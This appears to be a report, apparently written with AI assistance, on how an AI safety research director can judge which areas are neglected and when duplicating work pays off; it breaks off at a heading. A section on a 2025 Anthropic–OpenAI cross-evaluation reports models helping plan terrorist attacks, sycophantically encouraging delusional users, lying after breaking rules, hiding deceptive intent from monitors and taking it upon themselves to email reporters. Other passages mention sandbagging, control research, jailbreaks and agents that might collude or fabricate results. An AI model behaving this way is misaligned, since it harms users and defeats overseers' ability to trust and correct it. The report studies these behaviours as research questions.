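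Chalkidis and Søgaard found the same gap using different search terms and a different collection of papers. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, 10 concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, which is losing a skill by leaving the work to AI. If two counts made in different ways both come out near zero, the director can be fairly confident that few people publish in that area.

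Staff estimates for single areas are rougher. A public listing of technical safety work in 2025 gives estimates of 5 to 50 full-time staff for control, 10 to 50 for tests for sandbagging, and 100 to 200 for reverse-engineering how models compute their answers. The director can't conclude much from ranges this wide. Her team of ten would triple the number of people working on control if there are now 5, but increase it by only a fifth if there are 50.

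Some surveys of the field are also narrower than they look. Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects across AI safety and governance. Its summary of his report describes a review of 34 areas and 77 organisations. Dickens writes that he reviewed just two areas, advocacy about the risk of extinction and making advanced AI go well for animals, and that he spent an hour on some topics that could have filled a doctoral thesis. He left out technical research partly because he lacked the expertise and partly because many funders already look for neglected ideas there. A director can therefore learn little from his report about which technical areas are neglected.

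The summary also puts funding for getting safety ideas adopted, for example by lobbying and drafting laws, at less than 10 per cent of funding for research. Dickens says he did not seriously try to estimate this, but he cites Jason Green-Lowe, who estimated from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. Research probably does get more funding, but the 10 per cent figure is a guess.

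### Why counts are incomplete and out of date

Companies do not publish everything they learn. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that the companies and universities in their sample published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They suggest that Google DeepMind may be keeping results from competitors, and that it has gone from being purely a research laboratory to developing Google's Gemini models. If a company stops publishing on a subject but continues to work on it, counting papers will make the subject look neglected when it isn't. Mental health may be an example. Chalkidis and Søgaard found almost no papers on it, but the count of company safety staff in Mint's column included people who work on users' mental health.

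Even published work appears long after someone decided to do it. Suppose a team starts a project in January 2025, submits a paper in the autumn and presents it at a conference in spring 2026. The count in *Whose Safety?* would omit this project, because it stops at 2025, as several conferences had not yet published their 2026 papers. A director who consults the count in late 2026 will mainly see work that people chose in 2024 or earlier.

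A small area can change a lot in that time. According to *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), the TrustNLP workshop on trustworthy language technology had 2 papers on explaining models in 2025 and 11 in 2026, out of 41. Researchers had moved from explaining a model's answers after the fact to examining its internals. One workshop is a very small sample, but many areas of AI safety are no bigger than this workshop.

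Papers that fit several areas cause a different problem. If researchers train a model to hide an ability and then look for it with an interpretability tool, their paper could count as work on sandbagging, model organisms or interpretability. *Whose Safety?* gives each paper one area, so the other two would appear emptier than they are. It lists 2 papers on control and 18 on monitoring, and a control researcher might well count some of the 18 as control. The director can partly avoid this problem by searching for her own question in every area that might contain it. For a narrow question she may have only a few dozen abstracts to read, which would take little time compared with a year's work by ten people.

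Finally, an area can have many papers but little progress. People often use citations to judge quality, but researchers may cite a method because it improves products, whether or not it solves the safety problem. Measured by citations, companies contribute far more than their number of papers suggests. In the data that Strauss and colleagues collected, the average company paper on generative AI had 78 citations and the average university paper had 22.

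A more direct approach is to look at what the papers test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out a plan to sample at least 30 alignment papers from four areas and have two people code each one for five research practices. One of these is worst-case evaluation, which tests how a method performs under the worst possible conditions. The paper reports a rate of zero for this practice in both training on human feedback and mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a model's internals). A sample of 30 gives only seven or eight papers per area, so the true rates may be well above zero. If a larger sample showed the same pattern, a director would have found a gap within two of the most popular areas that counting papers by area could not reveal.

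### What companies have reason to study

Counts describe past work, so the director also needs a way to predict future work. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) tried to forecast which areas the leading companies would cover and which they would leave to others. They collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accident or misuse. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked at the company. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the research approach that fitted it best. Nine approaches had at least one paper, and two others that academics and non-profits were exploring had none.

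They then asked what each company would gain from research on each approach. The research might improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The table gives the counts and the resulting forecasts.

| Approach | Papers | Share | Forecast for company research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Remains common |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Remains common |
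| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Remains common |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Remains common |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Remains rare |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Grows somewhat |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Remains rare |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Remains rare |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Grows if outsiders show that it works |

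Human feedback comes first because it benefits a company in all three ways. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it more helpful, less likely to embarrass its maker, and less likely to produce text that a law forbids. But Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favour the versions that were ready to use and give less attention to speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges. A director could find neglected work among the speculative versions, even though human feedback as a whole is the most crowded area in the table.

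By contrast, companies have incentives to avoid research on model organisms. A company that deliberately builds a deceptive model may frighten the public and give regulators a reason to act. If one of its products later causes harm, a court may be more likely to find the company negligent, because its own research had shown the danger. No company gains much from work on multi-agent safety, because when several companies' systems interact badly, it is hard to say whose fault it was. Safety by design, which means replacing today's methods of building AI with ones that are safer from the start, would take years and do little for current products. But the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had put £59 million into one version, so an area that companies neglect is not necessarily neglected by everyone else.

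The zeros in the table leave out some relevant work. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research and had helped to create Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among AI systems. The search missed Melting Pot because of details such as who its first author was and which words were in its title. An earlier version of the study also left out relevant papers because of an error in the code. Delaney and colleagues add that robustness is probably better covered than its 10 papers suggest, since publishing a defence can help attackers get around it.

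Delaney and colleagues chose to leave the companies' values out of their analysis because nobody could say how a general concern about AI risk would affect the choice between approaches. This may be the analysis's main weakness. Anthropic wrote 12 of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues concede that its history and values might explain this better than any commercial incentive. Strauss and colleagues think that beliefs about existential risk have shaped company research alongside the profit motive. If that is right, the research a company covers can change when researchers move. An analysis of commercial incentives would not have predicted, for example, that OpenAI would disband its Superalignment team in 2024 and that Jan Leike, who had co-led it, would go to Anthropic to continue similar work.

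Companies' incentives may nonetheless help predict what academics will study too. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that academics increasingly follow the companies, which have more money and computing power and hire away many of the best people. They also think both groups prefer to study harms that are easy to identify in text or images, since those are easier to measure and publish on. They admit this explanation rests largely on their own perception. If they are right, an area that companies have no reason to study will also attract fewer academics than one might expect.

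### The forecast two years later

Control has changed the most. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly labelled as control research. The public listing for 2025 has 22, and the organisations involved include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit Redwood Research. This growth fits the forecast that companies would take up control if outsiders showed promising results. It also shows the danger of relying on one count, because a director who saw only the 2 control papers in *Whose Safety?* would have thought the area was still almost empty.

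The evidence on model organisms is mixed. *Whose Safety?* found only 3 papers, but the listing has 17 on emergent misalignment alone. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to misbehave at one narrow task may start to misbehave in many other ways, and researchers study this by building such models. But the forecast was about companies, and non-profits such as Truthful AI did part of this work. Delaney and colleagues had also made an exception for Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the approach and might continue it against their commercial interest.

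Multi-agent safety has grown more slowly. The listing has 24 papers in its two most relevant categories, with 20 to 25 staff between them, and the experts in the 2025 survey thought the area deserved more attention. Companies seem more likely to have left room for others here than in the other two areas at the bottom of the table. But they are selling more and more systems that act on their own, which Delaney and colleagues recognised would make the area more useful to them. A fair test of the whole forecast would repeat the original search from August 2024 onwards, with the same three companies and the same categories.

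In the meantime, a director can look for signs of what organisations plan to do. Delaney and colleagues noticed that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds multi-agent research. This suggested more interest in the area at both companies than their papers did. They also mention a Google DeepMind competition on unlearning that drew entries from more than a thousand teams. Dickens lists recent calls for research proposals from four funders. The director can learn from such calls what funders will pay for next year, although so can everyone else who reads them. She can also ask the few teams closest to her project what they are working on.

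### Forecasts that someone can check

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated the neglect of ten research areas out of 10, for 2015, for 2020 and, as a forecast, for 2030. Here are his ratings for five of the areas.

| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
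| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 |

He reasoned much as Delaney and colleagues did. He expected companies to invest in interpretability because developers who understand their systems can improve them faster. Preference learning, which means teaching AI systems what people want, already mattered to advertisers. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents and their decisions, had no similar commercial demand, and he did not expect universities to take it up unless someone persuaded them.

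Most of Critch's forecasts look accurate so far, four years before they fall due. Interpretability is the largest safety area in *Whose Safety?*, and human feedback, which covers much of preference learning, was the largest in the company papers. Agent foundations has 37 papers in six years, or 1.7 per cent of the safety total. It may have become more neglected, although Critch expected it to become slightly less so. He thought around half of the world's progress in it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has since moved away from the area because it no longer expected results in time.

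Critch's forecast that interpretability would grow may have come true for a different reason than the one he gave. He expected product development to drive the growth, but Delaney and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's values explain much of it. If they are right, the area depends more on one company than his reasoning implies. A company with a commercial need for interpretability will probably keep paying for it, whereas one that funds it out of conviction may stop if its leaders change their minds.

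The forecasts in Critch's table also depend on what work each area's name covers. He forecast a neglect score of 0 for multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by interacting, because he expected researchers to use it to train more capable systems. He thought most of this work would do little for safety. A director who applied the forecast to multi-agent safety would wrongly rule out that area.

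Critch called his scores "entirely subjective" and did not say what would qualify an area for a 2. For human-robot interaction, he said his score reflected how many researchers he would like to see in the field. If he had scored it by size, he would have given it 4, 3 and 2 for the three years instead of 5, 4 and 3. His "neglect" therefore covers both areas with few people and undervalued areas, and two fair-minded judges in 2030 could disagree about whether he was right.

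The director can write forecasts that avoid this problem. For example, she could forecast a 60 per cent chance that in 2028, at least five papers with a first author at Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI will have multi-agent safety as their main subject. She would add a rule for deciding what a paper's main subject is. Delaney and colleagues put their code and list of papers online, so she would not have to invent a method. After a few years of forecasting, she would know whether events she calls 60 per cent likely happen about 60 per cent of the time, and how far to trust her judgement that an area will stay empty.

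### When AI systems do more of the research

Forecasts like these assume that research will take about as long as it did before. Delaney and colleagues expected AI systems to do much more of the work. Their example was OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in GPT-2, an older and smaller model. In 2024 they judged that attempts to automate whole research projects had achieved limited success. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the director should plan for research to move faster.

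A simple model shows what this would do to her chances. Suppose that results which would make her project redundant arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that none arrives during a project lasting T years is

P = e^(−λT).

If such a result arrives once every two years on average, λ is 0.5, and a one-year project has a 61 per cent chance of finishing first. If automation triples everyone else's pace and leaves hers unchanged, λ rises to 1.5 and her chance falls to 22 per cent. If her team also works three times as fast, the project takes four months and her chance returns to 61 per cent.

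Automation makes duplication more likely mainly when some organisations get more of it than others. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to get more, because they can use their best models before anyone else and are good at fitting AI into their work. The effect would probably differ by area. AI systems can try many solutions where a computer can score each attempt, as with attacks on a model's defences, which either succeed or fail. They would help less where the hard part is deciding what to measure, as it may be in multi-agent safety. A non-profit director who expects to have weaker tools than the companies has a reason to prefer such areas.

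Headcounts would also become less informative. A company team with three researchers and a thousand AI agents would appear as three people in a staff estimate, although the team might do more research than a university department. Computing power would be a better measure, but outsiders can look up a team's members far more easily than its computing budget.

When research speeds up, forecasts of which areas other organisations will cover go out of date sooner, even if every organisation speeds up equally. If research goes three times as fast, a director who used to check other organisations' plans once a year would have to check every four months to be equally well informed.

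## When is it worth repeating work that others are already doing?

A second attempt at a promising problem sometimes does more good than a first attempt at a different one. If the director learns that a company is already working on the problem she had in mind, crossing it off her list could be a mistake, because the company may fail.

### Parallel attempts

Suppose two problems, A and B, would be equally valuable to solve. Each team that works on A has an independent 20 per cent chance of solving it, while a single team on B has a 15 per cent chance. The first team should work on A. If a second team joins it, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 20 to 36 per cent. The second team adds 16 percentage points on A, more than the 15 it would add on B. A third team would add only 12.8 points on A, so it should work on B.

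If each team has a chance p and n teams are already at work, one more team adds

p × (1 − p)^n.

A second team adds less than the first only because both might succeed, making one success redundant. Two teams rarely both succeed on a hard problem. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the second raises the chance of at least one success by 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as the first. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the second adds 16 points, a fifth of what the first did. The director should therefore worry most about overlap in work that is likely to succeed, such as writing a test by a familiar method.

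### Attempts that fail together

Two teams that use the same approach may fail for the same reason. Suppose everyone working on A relies on one approach, which has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, each team has a 40 per cent chance of success; otherwise, they all fail. A lone team still has a 20 per cent chance, but two teams together now have 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), or 32 per cent. The second team adds only 12 percentage points, so it should go to B.

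| Teams on A | Chance of success, independent attempts | Chance of success, one shared approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% (adds 16 points) | 32% (adds 12 points) |
| 3 | 48.8% (adds 12.8 points) | 39.2% (adds 7.2 points) |

The second team could also stay on A and try a different approach. If the soundness of its approach is unrelated to that of the first, the attempts are independent again and the second team adds 16 points. If exactly one of the two approaches must be sound, the teams can never both succeed, and the second team adds the full 20. Even a somewhat worse approach can be better than repeating the first. One with an 18 per cent chance of success, independent of the first, would add 0.8 × 18, or 14.4 points, which is more than the 12 from repetition but less than the 15 from moving to B.

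Different approaches to the same problem overlap less than they seem to. When a research director finds another team working on sandbagging, she needs to know what that team's success depends on. If the team is looking for signs of hidden ability inside the model, and she plans to retrain the model to bring that ability out, her project may be worth almost as much as it would be without the other team.

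### Credit for being first

Researchers seldom choose projects by this calculation, and many of them want credit for a discovery. Philosophers have asked whether that desire leads researchers to divide themselves sensibly among approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule, using either X-ray crystallography or guesswork with toy models. All agree that any one chemist has a better chance with crystallography, so they all choose it. If only guesswork with models can work, they never find the structure.

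In the simpler version of his model, the chance that method i succeeds with n workers is

pᵢ(n) = pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)),

where pᵢ is the method's chance with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that N equally able chemists will all work on the molecule, that they know these chances, and that at most one method can succeed. The best number to put on method I is then

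n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, k is 0.5, and methods I and II have ceilings of 60 and 30 per cent. The best split puts 11 on method I and 9 on method II, which gives an 89 per cent chance of finding the structure. If all 20 use method I, the chance is 60 per cent.

If the chemists care only about a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it, each chemist will switch whenever the other method offers a higher chance per person. They stop switching when 14 use method I and 6 use method II. This gives the community an 88 per cent chance of success, nearly as high as an ideal planner could achieve. Slightly too many chemists still use method I, because they compare the average chance per person rather than how much one more person would add to the community's chance. The fourteenth person on method I adds less than 0.1 percentage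 points, but would add about 0.6 on method II.

The prize works less well if a method achieves little until several people use it. In Kitcher's second version, returns follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose that each method needs ten people to reach its ceiling and that 40 chemists are all using method I. Each has a 1.5 per cent chance of winning the prize. Anyone who switched to method II alone would have less than a 1 per cent chance, so nobody switches. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move a whole group. If ten people switch together, each has a 3 per cent chance, and the community's chance rises from 60 to 90 per cent. A director with ten staff could do this.

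Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, examines the rule that gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He treats reward schemes as ways to allocate resources among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. He argues that the priority rule does this well where a second success adds little, as with discovering a molecule's structure. His account assumes that scientists know how many others are working on each programme and how likely each programme is to succeed. In AI safety they often don't, because companies keep some of their work private, so too many teams may work on a problem that a company has nearly solved. The rule is also likely to draw too few people into work that is valuable because it repeats earlier work, such as checking a safety claim, since it gives no credit for coming second.

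### Who joins a race

Kitcher's chemists all work on the same molecule. In Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016), in *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, by contrast, scientists can stay out of the race and carry on with their ordinary research. Everyone agrees that the problem matters and knows how able the others are. A scientist who enters expects a payoff of

U = (V − xd) × h/H − F,

where V is the prize for being first, h is her own ability and resources, and H is the total for everyone in the race. The problem's difficulty is d, x is the value of the other work that entrants give up, and F is the cost of getting started. She enters if U is at least zero.

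In one example from Bergstrom and colleagues, V is 20, d is 5, x is 1 and F is 4. Alice, a renowned scholar, has an h of 10, Bob has 5 and Carol has 4. If Alice and Bob race, Alice expects a payoff of 6 and Bob expects 1. Carol would expect to lose 0.84 by joining them, so she stays out. Alice and Carol could race without Bob, but Bergstrom and colleagues consider that less plausible, because Carol has less to gain than Bob and more to lose if she and Bob both enter. They predict that the best-equipped researchers will take on a big new problem and the rest will keep away. In AI safety, the best-equipped researchers will often be at companies.

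A race to solve a problem can attract too many teams or too few. Suppose that one team would take ten years on average and two equal teams would take five. An immediate solution would be worth 12 units to society, which discounts later benefits at 10 per cent a year. Ignoring the other work that the teams would give up, the expected benefit is 6 units with one team and 8 with two. If entering costs each team 5 units, society is better off with one team, because the second adds only 2 units of benefit. But if the prize for solving the problem first is also worth 12, the second team enters because it expects to win half of it, or 6, all of which comes out of the first team's share. If the prize is worth only 4, nobody enters, although one team would have left society 1 unit better off.

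Their formulas imply that if researchers bear the full costs and the winner receives the full social value of the solution, too few researchers never enter and too many often do. Too few enter when the credit is worth much less than the work. The director, who wants the problem solved and does not need the credit, can therefore expect famous problems to be crowded and to find more room on useful problems that bring little prestige.

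Publishing partial results can also discourage other researchers from continuing. Bergstrom and colleagues describe two microbiologists, Daniela and Elton, studying how a bacterium moved from songbirds to poultry. The first stage is to sequence its genome, and the second is to work out how the mutations act. If they can publish the first stage separately, both work on it, but Elton, who has fewer resources, finds the second not worth the cost and leaves Daniela to finish alone. If only a complete answer earns credit, both stay to the end, and society is better off by their measure (55.28 against 51.03), even though each has to do the first stage without the other's results. The example shows only that sharing can slow research down. If the second stage costs 5 units instead of 6, Elton stays even when the first can be published separately.

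These models assume that scientists choose their projects. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, looked instead at which laboratories train the next generation. In her simulation of 100 laboratories, cautious ones succeed 80 per cent of the time and earn 1 unit of credit for each success. Risky ones succeed less often but earn between 2 and 20 units. The laboratories with the most credit are the most likely to have students who start their own. This favours risk-taking if students inherit the ability to choose successful projects, since a few risky laboratories become extremely successful. If students don't inherit that ability, cautious research tends to take over, even if no scientist decides to be cautious. A field could therefore lose its unusual approaches, which overlap least with everyone else's work.

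### Checking results

Checking a published result can be worth a lot if the result might be wrong, even though a second success may be wasted when teams are racing to solve the same problem. Suppose a company reports that its model cannot help with cyber-attacks, and the director thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that this is false. If a check would expose an error nine times out of ten, it has an 18 per cent chance of exposing one. Having her team run the check is worth a great deal if exposing an error would lead a regulator to delay the model's release, but little if nobody would act differently.

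A check can fail for the same reason as the original test, just as separate attempts can share a cause of failure. If half the possible errors come from mistakes in running the company's test and half from flaws in its design, an exact repeat can reveal only the mistakes in running it, and her 18 per cent falls to 9. A different test of the same claim could reveal both kinds of error. An exact repeat is still useful when she suspects that the original team was careless or ran too few trials.

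Competition to publish first may make research less reliable, and so more worth repeating. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2019), in *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*, simulated scientists racing to be the first to obtain a statistically significant result. Larger samples made their results more reliable but took longer to collect, which gave rivals time to publish first. Over time, competition pushed the simulated scientists towards smaller samples and made their science less reliable. If AI safety works the same way, results most need checking in the areas with the most competition, where a new project is also most likely to duplicate someone else's.

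### What two companies found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both companies switched off some of the external filters that would have interfered with the tests. They published the results in August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of this joint exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, mostly by having a version of its model Claude invent situations and play the user in long conversations. Another copy of Claude then scored the transcripts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks, when the developer's standing instructions encouraged it. Every model except o3 had some trouble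 with sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). The worst cases, in which a model came to encourage a user who seemed delusional, were most common with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas. Both were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests for invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more. To test for scheming, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each to see whether a model would break a rule and then lie about it, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

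It is harder to say what either company would have missed alone. OpenAI says that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. But some of Anthropic's tests covered behaviour that OpenAI had given less priority, such as whistleblowing. In one simulation, GPT-4.1, while running a city's water supply during a drought, emailed reporters about orders that favoured luxury hotels over slums. OpenAI also noticed that when o3 planned to lie, its written reasoning usually included the plan explicitly, whereas Opus 4's often didn't mention deception at all. A monitor that searches for such statements might work on one model and fail on the other, and a company could not learn this by studying only its own models.

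The exercise also exposed faults in the tests. OpenAI's automatic grader marked many acceptable answers as failures, especially when Claude steered a harmful request towards something harmless instead of refusing outright. After reading the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the reasoning models on one jailbreak test. Anthropic had designed its tool-use format around Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with it in about 6 per cent of transcripts. Two of Anthropic's own methods also disagreed about o3, which did as well as or better than the Claude models in most of the tests, but no better when a second auditing program searched freely for ways to make each model misbehave.

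Both companies tested models through the interface for software developers, so both left out the finished chatbots that most people use. They also compared results before publishing, and as competitors they share an interest in looking responsible. The exercise was therefore a useful check but not a fully independent one. Both companies have since released much more capable models, so the scores matter less now than the faults in the methods.

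Bowman and colleagues expect such joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and the testers know the other company's models less well. They think publishing test materials would have a wider effect. OpenAI wants more standard tools for running tests and thinks independent evaluators, such as the US and UK government institutes, could help with this. A non-profit could help with either, or write tests that neither company has thought of. Repeating the companies' own tests on the same models would add less, unless someone had reason to doubt how the companies ran them.

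### Repetition by AI research agents

Groups of AI agents can repeat one another's work far faster than people can. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026), in *MACC*, warn that many agents working without shared records may run the same experiments repeatedly, wasting computing power and energy. They propose a common board on which agents owned by different organisations would record their methods, settings, intermediate results and attempts at replication. When one agent reproduced another's result, both would earn a reward, whereas the priority rule does not reward such checking.

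Shared records would not help much if all the agents thought alike. The approach in the earlier example has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. If each agent, like each earlier team, has a 40 per cent chance of success when the approach is sound, ten agents together have a 49.7 per cent chance of solving the problem, and even a thousand cannot exceed 50 per cent. Ten agents on each of two such approaches, independent of each other, would have about a 75 per cent chance. An organisation that runs a thousand copies of one model may get many attempts but few different ideas, so it might gain more by using several models or assigning different approaches.

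The board could even make this worse, because if all the agents can see which direction looks promising, they may all follow it. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards might also lead agents to fabricate results, or lead an agent and its supposed checker to collude. They have not yet tested their proposed design, so it is unknown whether the board would reduce repetition more than it reduced variety.

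## What rules do research organisations use to divide the work?

Research directors seldom know enough about other teams to calculate what their own team would add, so organisations mostly use rules of thumb, some of which they publish as grant criteria or research agendas. Each rule relies on an assumption about how other organisations behave, and gives bad guidance when that assumption is false.

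### Leaving commercial work to companies

One rule is that non-profits should leave research to companies if the companies can make money from it, because the companies will probably fund it and non-profits can do more good elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, includes this rule in the *Assessment Criteria* it uses to judge applications. The criteria include how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without the charity's money, and proposals with significant commercial potential are less likely to score well.

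The Cooperative AI Foundation calls this criterion neglectedness, but judges it by counterfactual impact rather than by how many people work in the area. A project can do well in a crowded area if nobody else is about to attempt it, or badly in an empty one if a company is about to start work there. The foundation also gives lower priority to problems that several groups are knowingly racing to solve, since someone will probably solve them anyway. Delaney and Guest argue in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps* that governments and philanthropists should fill the gaps that companies leave.

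The rule misleads when a company has a reason to do only part of the work. A company that sells AI shopping agents will want to stop other agents from cheating its customers, but it has much less reason to study whether thousands of agents, each serving its own customer well, could together make prices unstable. Both questions belong to multi-agent safety, so if a director left the whole area to companies, nobody might study the question about prices. The foundation's wording helps prevent this because it refers to "very similar work" rather than the whole area.

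AE Studio, a software consultancy with its own alignment research team, argues on its website that an alignment method will survive further development only if it also makes the model more capable. Such methods should score badly on the foundation's criterion, because every company wants a more capable model. But a company may not know about a method or may doubt that it works. An outside team could then do a lot of good by showing that it works and leaving the rest to the companies, much as outsiders did with control.

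### Matching work to access, skills and independence

Some work suits only organisations with special access. In a 2025 list of research directions, Anthropic says that tests of whether models can help build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons should take place in secured laboratories in coordination with governments. It would like more high-quality tests of other abilities, such as doing novel research, with human results for comparison.

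AE Studio chose its research largely to suit its skills. It had spent years on brain-computer interfaces, and when it announced its alignment programme in 2023 it favoured ideas from neuroscience. One was to work out how the brain produces empathy and build something similar into AI systems. AE Studio suspected that others had neglected such ideas partly because alignment researchers mostly know mathematics and computer science and see little of the latest cognitive science. If that is right, the neglect is not evidence that the ideas are bad.

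AE Studio says its consulting profits let it pursue overlooked research without pressure to speed up the development of human-level AI. However, its website now describes the team as grant-funded, and a team that depends on grants has to consider what funders like.

Comparative advantage depends on what each organisation would give up, so an organisation can misapply this rule by asking only what it is good at. Suppose that in a year organisation X can produce 4 units of research in area A or 2 in area B, while Y can produce 3 in either. X gives up 2 units of A for each unit of B, while Y gives up only 1, so Y has the comparative advantage in B. If both choose B, the emptier area, they produce 5 units of B and none of A. If X takes A and Y takes B, they produce 4 units of A and 3 of B, which is 4 more of A and 2 fewer of B.

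The value of that exchange depends on what the units are worth. If every unit of B were worth three of A, both should go to B. But suppose returns diminish, so that the first 3 units of B are worth 3 points each and each further unit is worth 1, the same as a unit of A.

| X works on | Y works on | Output | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 7 of A | 7 |
| B | A | 3 of A, 2 of B | 9 |
| B | B | 5 of B | 11 |
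| A | B | 4 of A, 3 of B | 13 |

Suppose organisations X and Y both start in area A, and each assumes that the other will stay there. X could do 6 points of work in area B instead of 4 in A, and Y could do 9 instead of 3, so both move to B. Each choice is sensible given what the organisation believes about the other, but together they crowd B and produce 11 points, when they could have produced 13 if X had stayed in A.

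80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* uses a similar example, about two people choosing between research and outreach, to show when comparative advantage matters. It matters only if the other person responds to your choice and either returns diminish or the types of work depend on each other, as marketing and events do. If Y will stay in A regardless, X should go to B even though Y has the comparative advantage there, because the total is then 9 instead of 7. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Comparative advantage* likewise says that a severely neglected area may be worth entering even without a comparative advantage in it.

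Comparative advantage is also hard to estimate, since it depends on everyone else's options as well as one's own. 80,000 Hours finds it easiest when two people who know each other compare the same two roles. In the organisation's early days, Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were each deciding whether to run it or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though, leaving Matt aside, he might have done more good by earning money. Two research directors could make the same comparison in an afternoon.

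### Publishing plans and asking first

X and Y would not have crowded into B if either had told the other its plans. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* uses the term "single-player" thinking for treating other people's actions as fixed. It adds that information is worth more to a group than to one person, because everyone in the group can act on it.

AE Studio published ten research ideas in 2023, while still recruiting its alignment team. It called them first-pass guesses, invited criticism, including anonymous criticism, and promised small prizes for other neglected ideas. One commenter described a language model he had designed that might make it easier to get an AI system to represent itself and others in similar ways, a goal AE Studio was already working on. AE Studio replied that it preferred methods that did not depend on a particular design, since those were more likely to work on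 the most advanced models, and offered to continue privately. Both sides learned how their plans differed before doing much of the work.

Publishing an idea can also discourage others from working on it, even if nobody else is. AE Studio said that its list of ten ideas was not a set of implementation plans and that other groups might be better suited to some of them. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* puts AE Studio's team at about 15 full-time staff, or one and a half for each idea if it pursued all ten. A director who assumed that all ten were already being worked on would probably be wrong about most of them.

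AE Studio defends its wide range of ideas with a simple calculation. If each of 100 neglected approaches has an independent 1 per cent chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

This is a good argument for a whole field to explore 100 approaches, but a single team can manage far fewer. With ten approaches, the chance is just under 10 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is also only an assumption, and one commenter objected that some approaches are neglected for a good reason. If each approach had a 0.1 per cent chance, the overall chance would be less than 10 per cent even with 100 approaches.

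Anthropic's list could lead a director to make the opposite mistake of assuming that nobody is working on a topic because a company has asked for more work on it. Members of its alignment team described problems that they thought were important. Anthropic says it would like to see progress on many of these but lacks the capacity to work on them itself. It does research in some of the areas, and it is not coordinating outside work on any of them. The list is therefore good evidence of what a developer would find useful, but not of who else is about to start work on these problems.

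For example, Anthropic suggests automatically searching for inputs that a strong model understands and a weaker one does not, and says it knows of nobody who has explored this. If twenty groups read that and start at once, they repeat the mistake of X and Y on a larger scale. A director can reduce the risk by asking the most likely groups whether anyone has started and when they expect to publish. Company staff may not be free to answer, and groups that plan to enter an area may never do so. Some ideas are also dangerous to publish, and AE Studio's submission form let people mark them.

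### The Singapore Consensus

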